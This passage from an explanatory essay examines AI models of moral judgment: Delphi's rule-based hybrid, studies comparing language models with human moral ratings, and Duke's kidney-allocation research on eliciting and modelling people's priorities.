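4. The system drops some of the verdicts that contradict others, and the majority of the rest decides.

To choose which verdicts to keep in step 4, it maximizes

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps verdict i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is the verdict's weight. For each contradictory pair, xᵢⱼ is 1 unless the system keeps both. Dropping a verdict therefore lowers the score by the verdict's weight but raises it by one point for every contradiction removed. Delphi's verdicts on the whole situation and on rewritten versions of it have a weight of 3, and all others have a weight of 1. Dropping Delphi's original verdict raises the score only if that verdict contradicts more than three of the remaining verdicts.

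In the team's example, Delphi rated the phrase "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral. It rated two rewritten versions as negative, along with "mass genocide" on its own. The "do not kill" rule also gave a negative result, as did the final vote.

The hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally charged questions from the demo, and 2.0 points less accurate on Norm Bank. This modest gain doesn't make the system safe to rely on. Its greater advantage is that a reader can see which verdicts led to the answer and change a rule that seems wrong, which partly addresses the complaint that nobody can argue with Delphi. Jiang and colleagues say that they chose Gert's principles as a demonstration and that other rules would also work. Anyone who used such a system would have to decide which rules it should follow. The team considers Delphi unready to guide people's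 everyday decisions.

### Newer models as predictors of moral judgment

People now use general-purpose chatbots the way they once used Delphi. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a test of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared the models' predictions with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The predictions correlated highly with the ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations.

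Both results can be true because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the numbers. If people rate three acts at −2, 0 and 2, and a model predicts −4, 0 and 4, the correlation is perfect even though two predictions are far off. A model like this would be good at ranking acts from worst to best but unreliable for estimating how strongly people object to one of them.

The wording of a question still affects the moral advice that language models give. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama lean toward advising people to do nothing when they face a moral dilemma. The models also favor the answer "no", so two logically equivalent questions can get conflicting verdicts. If a user asks whether to report a colleague's mistake, and then whether to keep quiet about it, a model that answers "no" both times has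 contradicted itself, much as Delphi did.

A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* also provides firmer evidence of a Western slant than Delphi's verdict on gay people did. It found that language models overestimate the moral concerns of Western countries and underestimate those of others, as Dolan (2026) reported in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*. These models learned from far more text than Delphi did, but that has evidently not removed the slant. UMass Amherst (2026) reported that the researchers advise social scientists not to replace human participants with language models.

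Such studies take time, and newer models come out in the meantime. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and text-davinci-003 from 2022. Takemoto found that larger models come closer to the Moral Machine's human averages, so the newest models may also predict everyday judgments better, but how much better is not yet known.

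## Duke's kidney studies: asking first what should count

Delphi took questions about anything, while Duke's researchers studied one decision, which of two patients should get a kidney. They asked people which facts about the patients ought to matter before asking anyone to choose. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* describes a transplant surgeon who was called at 3 a.m. because a donor had died in a car crash. The surgeon was groggy, had a few minutes to pick a recipient and no time to review charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg wanted a program that could predict what such a doctor would decide when rested, informed and fair.

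### From a list of features to a model

Their method is a hybrid approach with six steps:

1. Ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. Edit the answers by merging duplicates, clarifying vague ones and adding features that ethicists have proposed.
3. Show the edited list to new people, and revise it until it separates relevant, irrelevant and controversial features.
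4. Invent pairs of patients whose relevant features conflict, and let people choose one patient or flip a coin.
5. Train a model of each person on some of their choices and test it on the rest.
6. Correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias.

The researchers pose conflicts in step 4 because people are better at naming relevant features than at saying how much weight each should get. The coin flip also shows which differences people consider too small to matter. Someone might flip a coin between a patient who would gain 14 years of life and one who would gain 15, but not if the first patient would gain only 5.

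In the team's early surveys, the vast majority of respondents agreed that race, gender, religion, political beliefs and wealth should not count. Almost everyone agreed that urgency, waiting time and the chance of success should count. Respondents disagreed about mental health, criminal records and dependents. Many wanted transplant centers to consider dependents and violent crime, which most kidney exchanges ignore.

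Step 6 is the most ambitious and the least developed. To measure the effect of ignorance, the researchers would give participants different amounts of information and see how their choices changed. To look for confusion, they would describe patients by three, six or nine features and check whether the weight participants gave a feature depended on how many others were listed. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that they had not tested all of these ideas, and that confusion is hard to distinguish from reasonable sensitivity to context.

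The Duke researchers would guard against bias by hiding features such as race from both the participants and the model. This is a version of Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose without knowing facts that might prejudice them. A postcode that correlates with race could still bias the model, so the researchers would also check whether black and white patients with otherwise similar features had the same chance of getting a kidney.

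The Delphi team had taken a different idea from Rawls, which was to look for patterns in people's judgments. The two teams also use Gert differently. Delphi's hybrid version applies his rules to reach verdicts. The Duke team looks to his work for features that survey respondents may have overlooked and asks new respondents whether those features matter, so the public can reject a suggestion from Gert, which Delphi's method doesn't allow.

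Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg objected that a purely bottom-up approach needs an enormous amount of data, because any word in a description might predict a judgment. They also objected that it is opaque, since a system that doesn't use human categories can't give reasons that people would recognize. Both objections predate Delphi's release in October 2021. The pair last checked their web links in November 2020, and Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues had already made similar points in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). Freedman and colleagues also warned that a system might learn "surface features" that predict judgments only in its training data, which is a fair description of what later went wrong with Delphi.

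The objection about data now looks weaker, because Delphi had already learned so much from web text that it needed only a tiny part of Norm Bank to reach most of its accuracy. Opacity is still a problem, and it matters more in a hospital than on a website that judges everyday situations.

### Breaking ties between transplant plans

Freedman and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method on kidney exchanges. A patient in an exchange has a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible, so the exchange looks for other patient-donor pairs they can swap with. Finding the plan that gives the most transplants is too complex to do by hand, and exchanges already use algorithms for it.

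The researchers asked 100 crowdworkers to name four features that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. The most common features to consider were age (80 responses), health-related behavior such as drinking (53), general health (44) and dependents (18). The researchers kept the top three. They had used age as an example in their instructions, which probably raised its total.

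Another 289 crowdworkers then judged all 28 pairs of eight imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. The young, healthy light drinker won 94.0 percent of comparisons, and the old heavy drinker with past cancer won 6.4 percent. Drinking mattered more than cancer. Among the older patients, the light drinker with past cancer won 36.3 percent of the time, while the healthy heavy drinker won 23.6 percent.

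The researchers used these answers to calculate a score for each type of patient, which served only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, treating all patients alike. Among the plans that achieve this number, it then chooses the one whose patients have the highest total score. It never accepts fewer transplants in order to include a higher-scoring patient, because the researchers had not asked the crowdworkers whether it should.

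Breaking ties made a large difference to some patients. In five-year simulations, the original algorithm and the new one each matched about 62 percent of pairs. The original matched all eight types about equally often, while the new one matched the top-ranked type nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked. Nearly all the change affected pairs that are hard to match by blood type, such as those whose patient has type O.

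When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the results barely changed. An exchange would therefore need the right ranking but not very precise scores. The ranking depends on which features the researchers included. Patients with dependents gained nothing from this system because it used only three features, and having dependents was not one of them.

Freedman and colleagues advised against using their weights in a real exchange. They said that age needs more than two values, that crowdworkers may not represent the public, and that people judging patients should be able to ask an expert what skin cancer in remission means for survival. They also said that patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff should have a say.

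### What a weighted sum leaves out

Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, in which a patient's chance of winning a comparison is their score divided by the sum of both patients' scores. In the lab's later work, each participant has their own weight for each feature.

As in the logistic model described earlier, the weighted differences between two patients add up to one patient's lead, which the model converts into a probability. Suppose that a doctor's past choices produced these invented weights:

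| Feature | Weight | Patient A | Patient B | Effect on A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 0.1 | 10 | 20 | −1.0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 0.2 | 6 | 2 | +0.8 |
| Dependent children | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Drinks per day before diagnosis | −0.3 | 1 | 4 | +0.9 |

Patient A leads by 0.2, so the model gives a 55 percent chance that the doctor picks A. The doctor can see why the chance is close to even. If the doctor decided that past drinking should not count, A would trail by 0.7 and the chance would fall to 33 percent.

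Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg doubted that moral considerations can simply be added up. Having five children may be a reason to give a parent the kidney, but perhaps not if the parent has been convicted of child abuse. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues tested the assumption in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) by interviewing 20 Americans about how they would choose who gets a kidney.

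Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. One considered only whether a patient had dependents, reasoning that a parent's death causes enormous suffering whether one child is left behind or two. In the invented example, ignoring the difference between one child and two would raise A's chance from 55 to 67 percent. A model that adds half a point for every child can't represent that view. Others counted dependents only if the patient or the children were young, so the weight of one feature depended on another.

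The participants also differed in how they handled hard cases. Some gave each patient points, much as the model does, while others relied on a single feature. Many said assigning weights was closest to their own strategy but couldn't give precise numbers. Four of the 20 changed their minds about something during the interview. One first called working hours irrelevant, but then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

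Despite these findings, a weighted sum can predict people's choices well. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) reports that logistic models of individual people correctly predicted about 90 percent of the choices in two sets of kidney decisions. For a simulated decision-maker with more complicated rules, a richer model was 78 percent accurate and the logistic one 76 percent, but only the richer model recovered all the rules. A simple model can therefore predict most choices correctly while giving the wrong reasons for some of them, which is a serious fault in a tool that users are supposed to inspect and correct.

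### People who change their answers

Modeling someone's moral views also assumes that those views are settled. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) found that people often gave different answers when they saw the same kidney case again, but each of its studies had fewer than 50 participants. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients described by eight features, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session.

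Response instability, the share of a person's answers to a case that differed from their most common answer, averaged between 6 and 20 percent, depending on the case. Someone who saw a case ten times and chose patient A eight times would score 20 percent. Answering at random would produce a score of about 38 percent over ten showings, so 20 percent is a lot.

People chose more consistently when nearly every feature favored the same patient than when the features conflicted. Those who took more features into account were also less consistent. The study may understate this inconsistency because it excluded people who failed attention checks or quit after one or two sessions.

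Instability in people's answers limits how well any model can predict them. The researchers trained a small neural network on each person's answers, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. For the least stable group, predictions also tended to get worse over time.

Keswani and colleagues name the Moral Machine and ETHICS, one of the sources of Norm Bank, among the datasets that researchers use as benchmarks for moral reasoning. They complain that methods for aligning AI with human morality often treat people's preferences as fixed, but they don't want a model to follow every change. The model should change when a participant thinks about addiction and decides to stop penalizing drinkers, but not when a participant ignores the drinking figures out of tiredness, because only the first has changed their mind. The recorded choices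 may be identical in both cases, so the researchers want future studies to ask people for their reasons.

Delphi's changes of verdict when users reworded a question are still a fault, even though the kidney participants were inconsistent too. The participants wavered mostly over close calls, whereas Delphi wavered over clear cases such as genocide and drunk driving. Their occasional slips would also partly cancel out over repeated questions, but adding "if it makes everyone happy" repeatedly pushed Delphi toward approval. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that wording influences people too, but they regard this as an error for the computer to correct. The study of 404 people shuffled the order of the features and the position of the patients without rewording the cases, so it can't show how often rewording would change people's answers.

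The Duke authors thank OpenAI for financial support in both the interview paper and the study of repeated cases. The 2020 kidney paper came out before the start date Duke University gives for the grant, and its authors credit other funders, including the Future of Life Institute and the Templeton World Charity Foundation. In the study of repeated cases, which appeared in conference proceedings in January 2026, Sinnott-Armstrong also discloses that he founded and owns the company Patient Preference Predictors.

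### Language models choose between the same patients

There would be less need for Duke's method if general-purpose chatbots already made these choices as people do. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with those of people in three earlier kidney studies, including the 289 crowdworkers. None of the four authors is at Duke, but Dickerson, of Mozilla AI, co-wrote the 2020 kidney paper. The other three are at Pennsylvania State University.

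The models agreed with people when one patient was clearly the better choice, but often disagreed when features conflicted. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents, the opposite of what most people chose. The two DeepSeek models always favored the younger patient, however much that patient drank, while people sometimes let drinking and cancer together outweigh youth.

The models' answers were also far more uniform than people's. Across 14 cases, 17.3 percent of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 percent of answers from the models, depending on the model. This is partly because the human figure comes from many people, while each model's figure comes from one system answering the same questions 60 times, and one person would also be more consistent than a crowd. Dickerson and colleagues reply that hospitals would use such a system this way, with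 one model answering every time. A hospital that relied on it would get only one side of a disagreement and might not learn that people disagreed.

They also tested whether the models would choose to flip a coin. People did so fairly often, but the language models rarely did, even when the researchers reworded the option as "I need more information". The option was relevant to Duke's research because *Indecision Modeling* (2020) studies indecision, while most earlier work covered only strict preferences. However, the lab's 2020 kidney study and its study of 404 people both used forced choices, without this option.

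Dickerson and colleagues gave four smaller models extra training on 30 choices from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more choices from each. The best model's accuracy rose from 58.0 to 76.7 percent, but a simple decision tree trained on the same choices reached 77.6 percent. The trained models also learned to flip coins, but more than 60 percent of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice. Language models released since then may do better, but an interpretable model that matches a language model on this task is the more sensible choice for a hospital.

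### How the method fares against the commentators' lessons

The method is best at addressing the warning about wording. A doctor who enters "four drinks per day" gets the same prediction no matter how they would have described the patient aloud. Some of the difficulty moves to the definitions, because somebody must decide which offenses count as serious crimes and whether an adult child with a disability is a dependent. But the hospital can settle those questions once, in public, and apply the answers to everyone.

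This approach only partly deals with prejudice. Leaving race off the list prevents the model from using it directly, and the proposed checks could catch some indirect effects. The warning about Western values still applies. All 20 people in the interview study lived in the United States, and Keswani and colleagues accept that moral views vary between cultures. Asking more Americans would make the estimates more precise, but they would still reflect only American views.

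The Duke team answers the complaint that AI lacks understanding by saying that its program needn't understand morality to predict what a doctor would say. An interpretable model also lets the doctor check the reasons. The interviews weaken this reply, since the reasons in the model may not be the doctor's own. Most participants thought AI could help with kidney decisions, but 17 of the 20 wanted it used cautiously, and many wanted a human to make the final decision. One hoped to feel less guilt by letting the computer "do the cold math." The researchers should worry about this use, because they want doctors to stop and think when the program disagrees with them, and a doctor who relies on it to feel less guilt may not do so.

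Without an agreed ethical theory, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg avoid choosing between Kant and utilitarianism, but they still draw on ideal observer theory, which looks to idealized judgments for guidance. They treat such judgments as evidence of what is right, not proof. They also argue that their method doesn't impose outside standards, since people already criticize one another for ignorance and bias. This works well for race, which nearly all their respondents rejected as a criterion. It doesn't settle whether holding a patient's drinking against them is prejudice or a sound moral principle, and more information won't settle that if respondents disagree about responsibility itself.

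The hardest question for the Duke team is still who chooses the moral framework. Freedman and colleagues let crowdworkers propose the features, but they recruited the crowdworkers, sorted their answers into categories and decided where to cut the list. For the study of 404 people, the researchers chose all eight features themselves after reviewing medical practice and earlier surveys. They included violent crime and dependents, on which the public had disagreed.

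Hospital committees make such choices too, often with less explanation. Freedman and colleagues describe the weights in many existing exchanges as opaque and ad hoc, so a published list with its survey results would be an improvement. They add that medical training doesn't especially help doctors judge how much a patient's children should matter. But they leave open who should join doctors in making that judgment, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say it is unclear how best to combine individual models. A hospital that followed every step of the method would therefore still have to decide whose answers to collect and how to count them.
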